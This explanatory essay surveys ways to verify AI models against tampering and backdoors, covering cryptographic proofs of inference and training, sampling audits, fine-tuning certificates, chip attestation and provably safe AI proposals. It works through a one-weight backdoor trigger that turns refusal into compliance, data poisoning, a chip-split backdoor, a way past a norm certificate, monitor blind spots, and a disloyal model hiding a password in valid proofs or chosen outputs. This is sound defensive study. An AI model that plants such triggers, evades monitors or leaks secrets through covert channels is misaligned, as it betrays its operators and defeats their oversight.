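The non-linear function in each layer is harder to prove. The equations use only addition and multiplication, so even a simple rule like "replace negative numbers with zero" takes a great many of them. According to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), these steps often account for most of the prover's computation unless the prover uses a lookup argument. In a lookup argument, the prover shows that each input-output pair in the computation appears in a published table of every allowed input and its correct output.

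Checking the pairs one at a time would be slow, so Solberg's system checks them in bulk. Pack each pair into a single number. Let $a_i$ be the pairs that the prover used, $t_j$ the rows of the table, and $m_j$ the number of times the prover used row $j$. If every $a_i$ is in the table, then

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{X-a_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{X-t_j}$$

and the verifier tests this at a random $X$. A false pair $a$ adds a term $1/(X-a)$ on the left that nothing on the right matches. There is one catch. If the prover uses the same false pair exactly $p$ times, the terms add up to $p/(X-a)$, which is zero in this field. A 32-billion-weight model needs over 100 billion lookups to process 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than $p$, so Solberg splits them into chunks of at most $2^{30}$ and checks each chunk separately.

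### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of the remaining work is matrix multiplication. A check named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds verifies a product much faster than anyone can compute it. Suppose a server claims that $C = AB$. The verifier picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix},\quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

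and suppose the server claims 51 in the bottom right corner instead of 50. With $r = (1,1)$, the verifier gets $Br = (11, 15)$ and $A(Br) = (41, 93)$, whereas $Cr = (41, 94)$. The lie is exposed. With $r = (1,0)$, both sides come to $(19, 43)$ and the lie survives, because this $r$ ignores the second column.

If the verifier chooses each entry of $r$ from 0 and 1, it misses this error half the time. Choosing from all $q$ elements of a finite field makes a miss much less likely. At least one row $h$ of the error matrix $C - AB$ isn't all zeros, and the verifier misses the error only if $h \cdot r = 0$. Whatever the other entries of $r$ are, exactly one of the $q$ possible values for an entry that lines up with a nonzero entry of $h$ makes this sum zero, so the probability of a miss is at most $1/q$. With Solberg's prime that is about one in two billion, and a second independent check lowers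 it to about one in $4.5 \times 10^{18}$.

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications, while the check takes $3n^2$. For $n = 4{,}096$, the check takes about 1,400 times fewer multiplications.

The server must commit to $C$ before it learns $r$. If it knew the verifier would choose $(1,0)$, it could put anything in the second column. In practice, the server usually derives the challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can't pick a convenient one and doesn't have to wait for the verifier to send one.

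Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to hold the weights, while the sumcheck protocol, which Solberg uses, needs only the commitment. Suppose the prover claims that four numbers add up to $S$. The prover treats them as the values of a low-degree polynomial $g$ at the corners of a square, so that $S = g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1)$.

1. The prover sends the polynomial $a(u) = g(u,0) + g(u,1)$. The verifier checks that $a(0) + a(1) = S$ and picks a random number $s$.
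2. The prover sends $b(v) = g(s,v)$. The verifier checks that $b(0) + b(1) = a(s)$ and picks a random number $t$.
3. The prover opens the single value $g(s,t)$ from its commitment, and the verifier checks that it equals $b(t)$.

If $S$ is wrong, the prover must either send a false polynomial or fail a check immediately. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a random challenge exposes the false one except with probability at most $d/q$. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The prover works back through the network this way, from the answer to the prompt, until only values it has committed to remain to be checked.

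### What a proof costs in 2026

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) estimate that a full proof takes hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. They say that making a proof typically takes at least a thousand times as much work as the computation itself, and they consider full proofs for such models still infeasible. Their main example is zkLLM, which took about 15 minutes to prove one inference. That was already good by the field's standards, since *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that the earlier system zkCNN took 88 seconds to prove the output of an image classifier about a thousandth the size of the model zkLLM handled.

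Results from November 2026 are a good deal better.

| System | Model | Weights | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | VGG-16, an image classifier | 15 million | 88.3 seconds per prediction |
| zkLLM | Language model | 13 billion | About 15 minutes per inference |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second in large batches |

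Sable, Solberg's system, runs on a single graphics processor (GPU). Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference, or about 90 times as long as inference on a faster conventional server, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Verification takes 19 seconds on one processor core and doesn't require a copy of the weights. FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights. The FlashProve figures here come from Solberg, whose own system competes with it.

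The two systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still verifies, but as a proof of the shorter reply. Solberg's proof covers the entire reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. But the proof isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a provider's secret weights. FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without this limit, in which the prover reads only the parts of the model that a request uses.

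Both systems also prove an integer version of the model instead of the original. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A developer who tested the original for safety would have to test the integer version too, because the proof applies only to that version.

Commercial claims need some care. The startup Attestable has announced that it solved practical zero-knowledge proofs, which it says were considered impossible, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its own benchmarks alpha results.

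A provider with secret weights could also commit to the wrong model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) cites work on a "Hollow-LLM" attack, which uses computationally trivial weights. A proof can be valid for such a model, so someone still has to vouch that the commitment belongs to the model the customer asked for. The developer could do this by signing the commitment.

### Checking only a sample

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the proving work by checking only a small part of each computation. The server records the output of every neuron and commits to the record with a Merkle tree. The client picks a random neuron in the last layer, requests the values that feed into it, and recomputes its output using the published model's weights. The client then repeats the check on one of the neurons that supplied those values, and continues back through the layers to the input. This cuts the proving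 time from minutes to milliseconds.

The method gives up exact correctness. It also gives up secrecy, because the client sees some of the weights. Its theorem covers a narrower kind of cheating, in which the server runs a different model whose outputs differ substantially from the correct ones. The paper acknowledges that a server can tamper with a language model's output in subtler ways that are very unlikely to be detected, and it leaves full security for language models as an open problem.

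Sampling works best against a provider that saves money by serving a cheaper model, because the provider cheats on every query. If each query has a 1% chance of exposing the fraud, 500 queries have more than a 99% chance of exposing it. Sampling is weaker against a backdoor, which may need to activate only once. The Lazarus attack changed fewer than ten neurons. If ten altered neurons were all in one layer of 4,096, a random path would include one of them about once in 410 tries. Every other neuron on the path would pass the check, because its output would be correct for the inputs it received.

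Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for two competing servers, at least one of which is honest. When the servers disagree, a referee finds the first step where their records differ by repeatedly halving the range. Narrowing a billion steps to one takes 30 rounds, and the referee can then compute that step. This gives an exact answer with little computation, but only if two honest servers always get identical results.

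### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training would close the gap in signed records. It has to cover every training step and show that each step started from the exact weights the previous one produced. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls this substantially harder than proving inference because training takes a long time and often involves random choices. But Anchuri and colleagues note that training happens rarely, so developers can tolerate slower proofs.

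Garg and colleagues defined zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that their model had about a thousand weights and that Kaizen, a later system for deep networks, takes 882 seconds per training step.

Progress since then has mostly come from proving less. Many developers fine-tune models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one LoRA training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that speed, a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks to prove on one GPU. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 seconds per step for its smallest adapters, which would cut the proving time for the same run to about two days. The final proof is 4.1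 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under a fifth of a second.

*zkLLMPoT* proves the outcome of training rather than every step. For models with up to 13 billion weights, proving a 512-token test takes at most 131 seconds, and committing to the weights of the largest model takes about another half an hour. None of these results covers the long initial training that turns random weights into a large language model.

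Proofs of training can help an investigation even when nobody knows in advance what to look for. In ZkAudit, the developer commits to the data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later request the result of a function of their choice, so they aren't limited to checking whether a particular document was in the data.

### Does a small change have a small effect?

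Instead of proving the training, a developer can prove that it changed the model only within certain limits. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, consider a trusted model with weights $W_0$, a fine-tuned version $W^*$, and the difference $\Delta = W^* - W_0$. Without seeing either set of weights, a verifier can check one of these limits:

- **Norm.** The square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most $\varepsilon$.
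- **Rank.** $\Delta$ is a sum of at most $r$ simple patterns, each a column vector times a row vector. LoRA adapters have this form.
- **Sparsity.** At most $k$ weights have changed.

The proofs are short because the permitted changes are highly structured. Shang and colleagues also show that for arbitrary changes, the work required has to grow with the number of weights.

These limits constrain the size or shape of a change and not what it does. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers unchanged. The first is the model's inclination to refuse a dangerous request. The second is 0 on ordinary text and 1 when a secret phrase appears. An attacker changes one weight:

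$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad W^* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input $(1,0)$, both versions return $(1,0)$ and the model refuses. On $(1,1)$, the original returns $(1,1)$, but the altered version returns $(-1,1)$ and the model complies. The change alters one weight and has rank 1 and norm 2, so it would pass under almost any policy that allowed useful fine-tuning. A tighter norm limit restricts how far one layer's output can move, but later layers can amplify a small difference. Shang and colleagues state that their certificates don't guarantee benign behaviour.

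Their norm certificate also looks weaker than they claim in their theorem. It adds up the entries of $\Delta$ with random plus or minus signs, checks that the total is below a threshold, and repeats this with fresh signs. For a permitted norm of 1 and an error probability of one in a million, the published formulas give 56 repetitions, a threshold of 6.09 and a guarantee that the true norm is at most 1.16. But if an attacker changes only one weight, by 6, every total is 6 or −6 and all 56 checks pass. Averaging the squares of the totals would catch this, because the average would be 36 instead of around 1.

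*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) comes closer to limiting the effect of a change. It assumes that the operator checks a model's internal state with a monitor that reads $Mx$, where $x$ is the state and $M$ is a public matrix. The monitor can't detect any direction $x$ with $Mx = 0$. One monitor examined in the paper, on the small language model GPT-2, missed 640 of 768 dimensions. A LoRA adapter has the form $\Delta = BA$, where $A$ selects what the adapter reads. The publisher builds the adapter so that $A = CM$ for some matrix $C$, and proves this in zero knowledge. Then $Mx = 0$ implies $\Delta x = BCMx = 0$, so the adapter can't respond to anything the monitor misses.

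In the example above, if the monitor reads only the first number, then $A$ must have a zero in the second position and the attacker's −2 is impossible. Making a proof takes 6 to 48 seconds. The certificate doesn't cover triggers visible to the monitor or a hacked server that loads a different adapter, and it depends on somebody having chosen the right monitor. Dahlem and Vieira describe it as a guarantee about one class of hidden channel, not about behavioural safety.

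### Rebuilding the model from its data

Rob Wiblin suggests checking a training record by retraining the model and comparing the weights, which is the most direct method. A verifier would need the data, the code and enough money for a second training run. Wiblin acknowledges in the 80,000 Hours compilation that rivals may refuse to hand over their data in many of the cases where the check would matter most.

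Rounding errors cause a more surprising difficulty, because when a computer stores numbers with limited precision, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. In the 16-bit format from the encryption example, which has eight significant binary digits, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so $(256 + 1) + 1 = 256$, whereas $256 + (1 + 1) = 258$.

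GPUs split long sums among many processors, and the order of addition, which affects rounding, depends on the software and on how many inputs are processed together. In a language model, these small differences can change a word, which then affects everything after it. In training, they carry over from one step to the next through the weights. Two runs can therefore produce different digests even if nobody has tampered with the model, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

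Developers could fix the order of every operation, or compute with integers as Solberg does. Both options limit how they can use their hardware. A verifier could instead accept small differences, but then an attacker can try to hide a change among them. *Seal, Then Sample* cites a paper on why approximate checks of single layers don't combine into a check of the whole network. Small permitted errors can add up, and an attacker may be able to choose their direction.

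Rebuilding with different tools would help against Ken Thompson's corrupted compiler, but different tools are also the most likely to round differently.

Even an exact match wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because rebuilding a model from poisoned data reproduces the backdoor. Carl Shulman's point about vulnerabilities planted in open-source projects also applies here. He still thinks a full history helps, because it gives inspectors more places to find a saboteur's mistakes.

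### Asking the chip

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about which software and data it is running. The chip computes normally, so the provider avoids the fifty-fold increase in computation that a proof requires. The customer has to trust the manufacturer's design and the secrecy of the signing key inside the chip.

The confidential computing company OPAQUE has built an open standard on this idea, the Weight Custody Manifest. It keeps a model's weights encrypted until the receiving machine passes a check. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange:

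1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker for a challenge, which it can use only once.
2. The processor, and the GPU if required, signs a statement that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a temporary key for receiving secrets.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the statement is fresh.
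4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only this program can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The challenge prevents an attacker from replaying an old statement from an honest machine. If an intruder switches off a server's signature check, the altered program has a different measurement, so it never gets the key. OPAQUE presents the standard mainly as protection for the model's owner. "WCM protects the model from the customer," says Imran Siddique, its chief platform officer. noze reports that Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs had sketched a similar way of releasing keys in June 2025.

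The standard is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration only runs both sides in one ordinary program with made-up evidence. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but not the GPU's signatures.

A more serious weakness is that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's key. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and Help Net Security notes that OPAQUE refers to this work and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. According to noze, NVIDIA's paper on confidential computing with the H100 puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. In her 2025 talk *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, the security researcher Fatemeh Ganji warned that attackers with access to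 a chip can sometimes extract information even when the chip computes on encrypted data. She said the right cryptography can stop some of these attacks, but with considerable overhead.

Someone with an extracted attestation key could claim to run the approved software, receive the weights and retrain them. So attestation is much better evidence that a remote hacker hasn't altered a model than that the owner of the building hasn't. A supplier whose model ran on the Pentagon's own machines would have only weak evidence that the Pentagon hadn't altered it.

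### Half a backdoor in the chip

The chip's manufacturer may also be disloyal. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo et al., 2025) splits a backdoor between an image classifier and the chip that runs it. The change to the model affects at most three neurons and is harmless by itself. Extra circuits in the chip complete the attack.

On the altered chip, the simplest version of the attack made the model misclassify every image with the trigger, across four datasets. Without the altered chip, the model got fewer than 1% of them wrong, as Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports. Two programs that scan models for backdoors found nothing, because they look for a trigger that makes the model misbehave, and the trigger has no effect until the model runs on the altered chip. Further training didn't remove the attack. The additional circuits took up at most around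 a tenth of a percent of the chip, small enough to be hidden by normal manufacturing differences.

The study covers image classifiers on custom chips for devices such as cars and phones, not the GPUs in data centres. Nobody has reported such an attack outside the laboratory. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, expects the approach to carry over to language models on custom chips, but his group is still working on that. He suggests inspecting the finished silicon and monitoring the model while it runs.

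HAMLOCK shows the difference between attestation and proof more clearly than a comparison of their computing requirements does. An altered chip could sign an accurate statement about its software and weights, then use its extra circuits to change the answer. A proof of inference would expose this because the committed weights don't produce the altered answer, so the proof's equations wouldn't hold. The verifier needs to trust only the machine on which it checks the proof, not the chip that did the work. However, proving inference takes fifty times as much computing, which makes it poorly suited to a small chip in a car.

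### A perfect proof of a bad training run

Even if proofs required no extra computation and covered all of training and inference, they would not prevent backdoors introduced through the training data. Suppose a developer commits to a dataset, trains a model and publishes a proof that this data and this code produced these weights. The proof would rule out a swapped model or an extra round of training. But 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would still give the model a backdoor, and the proof would still be valid.

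The statement also has to fix the random choices. Solberg requires a seed that the server didn't choose, because a server that chose its own might try many and keep a favorable answer. Training uses random starting weights and a random order of examples, so an insider who controlled them could run the training many times and submit a valid proof for whichever model suited them best.

A complete proof would confine the attacker to the data, the code, the random choices and the description of the procedure, all of which inspectors can examine before anyone uses the model. But the inspectors might not recognise a poisoned document. If they miss it and someone later types the trigger, the model will do what the attacker wanted, and the proof for that answer will still verify.

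## The case for proving the behaviour itself

Supporters of the third view want proofs about what a model does, to rule out backdoors learned from poisoned data. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro make the boldest case. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AI, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

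In *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, an interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Omohundro says he wants a proof that each action a model proposes is safe. He doesn't ask for a proof that a chatbot is good, because people may never understand language models well enough to produce one. One of his examples is a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order. Today the police can arrest someone who breaks the safety rules, but usually after the fact. Omohundro would build the rules into the synthesiser, so that it makes nothing without a proof that the order complies. He doesn't want a person to make this decision, because attackers can trick, bribe or blackmail people.

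The design is attractive to anyone worried about malicious reprogramming because a check on actions works with any weights, whereas a proof about a model's weights stops applying when somebody changes them. An attacker could swap the model, retrain it or feed it hostile instructions, and the synthesiser would still refuse an order without a proof. The defender has to protect only the checker, the machine it runs on and the rules.

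### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Finding one can be extremely hard, because a prover with ten choices for each line would have $10^{100}$ possible proofs of 100 lines to search. A checker only has to go through the 100 lines it receives. Tegmark and Omohundro point to MetaMath, a formal mathematics system whose checker is only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

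So it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Omohundro says that "even an untrusted, deceptive, horrible model" can supply one, because a false step fails the check. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. A correct proof is stronger than a digital signature in one way, because it doesn't depend on some problem being hard to solve.

They go further and argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. I think this is right in principle for a fully specified machine, but much weaker in practice. The only proof might be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that an attacker could violate the property. A device with just 300 bits of memory, for example, has $2^{300}$ possible states, more than the number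 of atoms in the observable universe.

### World model, specification and verifier

A year later Tegmark and Omohundro joined a larger group, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that testing can find failures but can't show that there are none. It compares AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

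Their proposal has three parts. Suppose a company has an assistant that handles email and knows the password to the payroll system:

- The **world model** describes what happens after the assistant acts, such as who can read a message sent to a certain address.
- The **specification** states which results are acceptable. It might require that the chance of an outsider learning the password in a year is at most one in a million.
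- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the assistant meets the specification if the world model is right.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only which outputs follow from which inputs. It can't check whether an email address belongs to an accountant or a thief.

In symbols, the assistant is a policy $\pi$, which takes everything it has observed and done so far and gives probabilities for its next action. The world model $m$ takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification is a function $\psi$ that gives each pair $(\pi, m)$ a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates a range for that value. If $\psi$ is the probability of a leak, the assistant passes when the upper end of the range is at most one in a million.

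The world model returns a set of distributions because some probabilities are unknown. Nobody knows how likely an attacker is to try a particular trick, so the model can list the tricks as possible, and the verifier must then cover them all. This resembles the security game for digital signatures, in which the attacker may ask for a signature on any message.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and want at least level 8. At level 8, the developer knows how much of the system's possible behaviour the tests have not yet covered. At levels 9 and 10, the verifier gives a reliable upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. Ordinary testing and automated searches for bad inputs rank lower, even when they use information from inside the model.

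### Programs that carry their own proofs

This approach has two precedents in programming. In 1998 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in his doctoral thesis. If you want to run a stranger's program, you publish a policy, for example that a program may read only its own memory. The stranger attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy. Your computer works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof. If the program reads item $i$ from a list of $n$ items numbered from 0, the proof must show that $0 \le i < n$.

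If somebody alters the program on its way to you, either the proof no longer fits it and the check fails, or the altered program still obeys the policy. You don't need a signature, and you don't need to trust the author. But the guarantee covers only what is in the policy. Early applications concerned basic properties such as type safety, which prevents a program from treating an ordinary number as a memory address, but a type-safe program could still email your payroll file to a thief.

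The second precedent is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, and rules out many common bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann's plan for a British research programme, reports that verified components such as seL4 held up when expert attackers tested them on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

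The original proof assumed that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later proofs covered the compiled program on some processors and showed that the kernel can keep programs apart. These proofs don't show that the programs running on seL4 are harmless, and they can't prevent physical faults. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program reads a row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Flipping the sign bit of one of a model's weights this way would change the model even if all the software were correct.

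seL4 could ensure that an AI model reaches the payroll database only through a small program that checks each request, but it wouldn't show that the model's messages are honest. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to prove that directly about a large network, because they think the inner workings of language models are too messy. They would use neural networks to discover good methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof. They don't expect the rewritten code to be slower or less capable. That seems optimistic to me, since nobody has turned a large language model into readable code that does the same job.

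### Answers that come with proofs

For questions with a definite right answer, a customer can do without a guarantee about the model. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes models that prove each answer to a verifier $V$, a short program that a person has written for one kind of question. $V$ can query the model several times before it accepts or rejects the answer.

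Write $F^*(x)$ for the right answer to question $x$. The verifier must meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** There is an honest prover that can convince $V$ of the right answer to every question.
- **Soundness.** For every prover $P$, every question $x$ and every wrong answer $y \ne F^*(x)$, $$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P] \le s$$ where $s$ is a small number, the soundness error.

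The prover in the second condition may have unlimited computing power and be designed with full knowledge of how $V$ works, so it could be a model that an attacker has reprogrammed in any way.

Amit and colleagues tried the idea on greatest common divisors. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to find the largest number that divides two given numbers and to prove its answer. Take 212 and 159. The answer is 53, and a suitable proof consists of two whole numbers $u$ and $v$ such that

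$$212u + 159v = 53$$

Here $u = 1$ and $v = -1$ satisfy $212u + 159v = 53$. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 53 divides both numbers. If a backdoored model answered 106, the verifier would find that 106 doesn't divide 159. If it answered 1, the division check would pass, but the model would also need integers $u$ and $v$ with $212u + 159v = 1$. None exist, because the left side is always a multiple of 53. In this case the verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

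The model itself comes with a much weaker guarantee. Amit and colleagues call it $\beta$-self-proving if it convinces $V$ with probability at least $\beta$ on questions drawn from a stated distribution. With $\beta = 0.95$ and $s = 0.01$, at least 94% of its answers are correct on average. The failures might all occur on questions that contain an attacker's trigger. But the customer needn't rely on the average, because $V$ checks each answer. The trigger can stop the model from giving an answer that $V$ accepts, but $V$ is still very unlikely to accept a wrong one.

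The error $s$ has to be small if the attacker gets many attempts. With an error of one in a thousand, an attacker who submits a thousand wrong answers gets one accepted on average. As with Freivalds' check, repeating the test with fresh random choices makes the error much smaller.

A correct answer can still contain a hidden message. In the example above, $u = 1 + 3k$ and $v = -1 - 4k$ also form a valid proof for any whole number $k$. A disloyal model could encode part of a password in $k$, and the verifier would accept the proof. Requiring the smallest possible $u$ would prevent this leak. Leaks are harder to prevent when a question has many good answers, as most requests to write a program do. If a model can choose among 16 equally correct programs each time, 32 replies are enough to leak a 128-bit key.

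The method also works only if someone can write a verifier, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses a trained network as the verifier, while *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person in that role. Either could judge a wider range of answers, but an attacker could poison the network's training, and people make mistakes. Another follow-up, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), concerns "doubly efficient" proofs, which keep the work manageable for both the honest prover and the verifier.

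### Three ways to say that a password must stay secret

A proof about a whole model needs a specification. For the assistant with the payroll password, one option is to require it to behave almost like a reference model that the company trusts:

$$d\big(F_\theta(x), F_{\text{ref}}(x)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every input } x \in X$$

Language models usually sample their words at random, so $d$ could be the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of replies. If the reference never leaks the password and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the new model leaks it in at most one reply in a thousand, whatever the trigger. Nobody has to list the ways it could leak. This bound would catch the backdoor that passed Shang and colleagues' limits on weight changes, because it restricts the model's behaviour.

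However, an attacker can ask more than once. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of getting the password, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of getting it at least once. Making $\varepsilon$ much smaller would fix this, but the new model could then hardly differ from the old one, which would defeat the purpose of most updates. And if the reference model has a backdoor, the new model can have it too.

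Instead, the company could forbid a certain kind of reply:

$$F_\theta(x) \notin B \quad \text{for every input } x \in A$$

Here $A$ contains all messages from people who aren't allowed to know the password, and $B$ contains all replies with the password in them. This covers every trigger, including those that no tester would think of. But the assistant could still leak the password by writing it backwards, or by starting twelve successive sentences with its twelve characters. We can't fix this by adding every coded reply to $B$, because any reply could reveal the password in a code agreed in advance.

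A better version compares what the assistant would do with two different passwords, $k$ and $k'$:

$$F_\theta(x, k) = F_\theta(x, k') \quad \text{for every } x \in A \text{ and all } k, k'$$

Changing the password must not change the assistant's replies or their probabilities, so the replies can't reveal the password, even in encoded form. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for rules of this kind, called hyperproperties, which compare several runs of a system. The rule can still miss a leak through the time the assistant takes to reply, unless the specification includes timing. It may also be too strict, because an assistant that reports whether a login worked reveals something about the password.

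An easier way to satisfy it is never to show the model the password. Ordinary software can log in on the model's behalf, and the equation then holds for any weights, including those an attacker chose. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Having separate software log in keeps the password secret, but a reprogrammed assistant could still send that software a request to pay the attacker's salary.

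The company could also accept occasional failures and limit how often they happen:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[F_\theta \text{ leaks the password on } x] \le \delta$$

$D$ is a stated distribution of inputs, such as the messages that customers normally send. This is the easiest of the three to check. If three million independent test messages produce no leak, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Interactive proofs might reduce the work. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) studies how to check an untrusted learner's claim about its error with less effort than repeating the learning, and *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) continues this line of research.

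A low failure rate would rule out an assistant that often reveals the password, but it offers very little protection against a backdoor. If the trigger is ten random letters, innocent customers would almost never type it, even though the attacker would type it every time. The company would need hundreds of trillions of clean replies to rule out such a trigger by testing.

### Who defines harm and loyalty?

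"Harm" is much harder to specify than a password. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that people disagree about borderline cases and that whether a piece of advice does harm can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. A developer can use a measurable stand-in, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system may find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm.

As a starting point, they define an event as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose the assistant refuses to make an urgent payment and the company loses a contract. If the default is that urgent payments go through, the refusal did harm. If the default is that no payment goes out without two approvals, it may not have. So whoever sets the default decides what counts as harm. The authors concede that applying the definition in a realistic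 world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

Loyalty has a worse version of the same problem. Suppose the assistant receives a message from the finance director's account asking for the payroll file. Sending the file is loyal if the director wrote the message and disloyal if a thief did, even though the words are identical. A specification based only on text can't distinguish these cases, so the verifier needs a world model that includes who sent the message.

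Andrew Dickson's main criticism is also of world models. His *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) points out that formal verification works by deduction from complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. Omohundro's DNA synthesiser, for example, could easily check that an order doesn't match a list of known viruses, but to prove that a new sequence is harmless, it would need a model of what the sequence does in a human body. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

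Even correct laws of physics wouldn't be enough for a safety proof. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. The laws could also be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This seems the least serious objection, since new theories of gravity are unlikely to affect how ordinary software works.

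Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe for 10,000 steps with a probability of at least

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

This figure isn't inflated, but it isn't reassuring either. It is also a better measure of accidental errors than of attacks, because an attacker will look for the steps where the model is wrong.

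Their second reply is that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. I don't find this convincing. An attacker needs to understand the world only well enough for one plan to succeed, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan the attacker might try.

The third reply is much better. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where other people can challenge them. A company that only tests its assistant assumes that future messages will resemble the test messages, but it may never state this. Developers can also monitor a stated assumption while the system runs, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose switching to a simpler backup system when observations contradict the world model.

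Supporters reply that people can start with easy specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that outsiders can't break into a computer before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct". Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict, so that people can decide which one they meant. These replies make a good case for verifying locks, operating systems and payment software, but they don't provide a definition of loyalty.

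### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched it. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. It wanted guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aircraft, and hoped to convince governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

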